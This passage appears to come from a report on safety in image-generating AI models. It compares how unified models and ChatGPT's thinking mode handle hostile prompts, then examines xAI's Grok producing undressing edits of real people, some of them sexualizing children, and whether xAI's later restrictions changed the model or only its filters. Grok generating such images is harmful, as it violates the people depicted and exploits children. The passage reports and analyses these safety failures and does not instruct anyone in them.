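The supplement also tests whether unified models make hostile prompts worse by elaborating on them. When the researchers asked Bagel, Janus and Janus-Pro to rephrase the long prompts, average toxicity fell from 0.368 to between 0.117 and 0.247. Rephrasing can thus soften a hostile prompt, which is another reason to doubt that safe-completion training accounts for all of the improvement in ChatGPT's thinking mode.

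A model with better understanding can draw a harmful scene that an older model would have garbled, but it can also recognize the harm and draw something else. The unified models in Leng's study drew the harmful scene more often than they avoided it. OpenAI's thinking mode, which was trained to recognize harm and draw something else, produced fewer violating images than its instant mode.

### Grok's image edits

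In December 2025, xAI gave all users of its chatbot Grok tools for generating and editing images. Users on X, the social network where Grok also operates, soon began asking it to undress people in photographs. According to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, at least 23,000 of the resulting images sexualized children. Cinder tried this kind of edit on FLUX.2 before the model was released.

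On January 14, 2026, X's safety team announced that it had introduced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, the German broadcaster DW reported. The team also blocked the generation of such images in places where they are illegal, and limited image creation and editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers. The company said the subscriber limit was meant to hold people who abuse the account responsible, according to PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it’s illegal*.

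The measures xAI explained are restrictions around the model. A block based on the user's country can't come from the weights alone, because the weights don't contain the user's location, and a subscription requirement doesn't change what the model can draw. The phrase "technological measures" could include retraining, but xAI didn't describe any.

Later reports are also consistent with xAI having changed access and filters rather than the generator. The next day, The Washington Times (2026) cited multiple reports that the restriction on edits was not yet working. In November, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies. According to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026), Virginia alleges that users could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website after the January announcement. If the same model ran on X, the app and the website, a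 change to its weights would have affected all three. But the allegation is unproven, and xAI may have used different models.

Virginia's lawsuit also cites Grok's published system prompt, which told Grok to "assume good intent" and placed few limits on sexual content. A company can rewrite such instructions in minutes without retraining the model, so a sudden change in Grok's behaviour would not be evidence of post-training either.

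xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that it tests and adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported an investigation that found explicit AI-generated images still on the platform. Images can stay online long after a generator stops making them, so this is evidence about moderation more than about the model. The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December. Settling whether the generator itself changed would take a test like Cinder's, with the same prompts and photographs on the versions from before and after January and the filters turned off.
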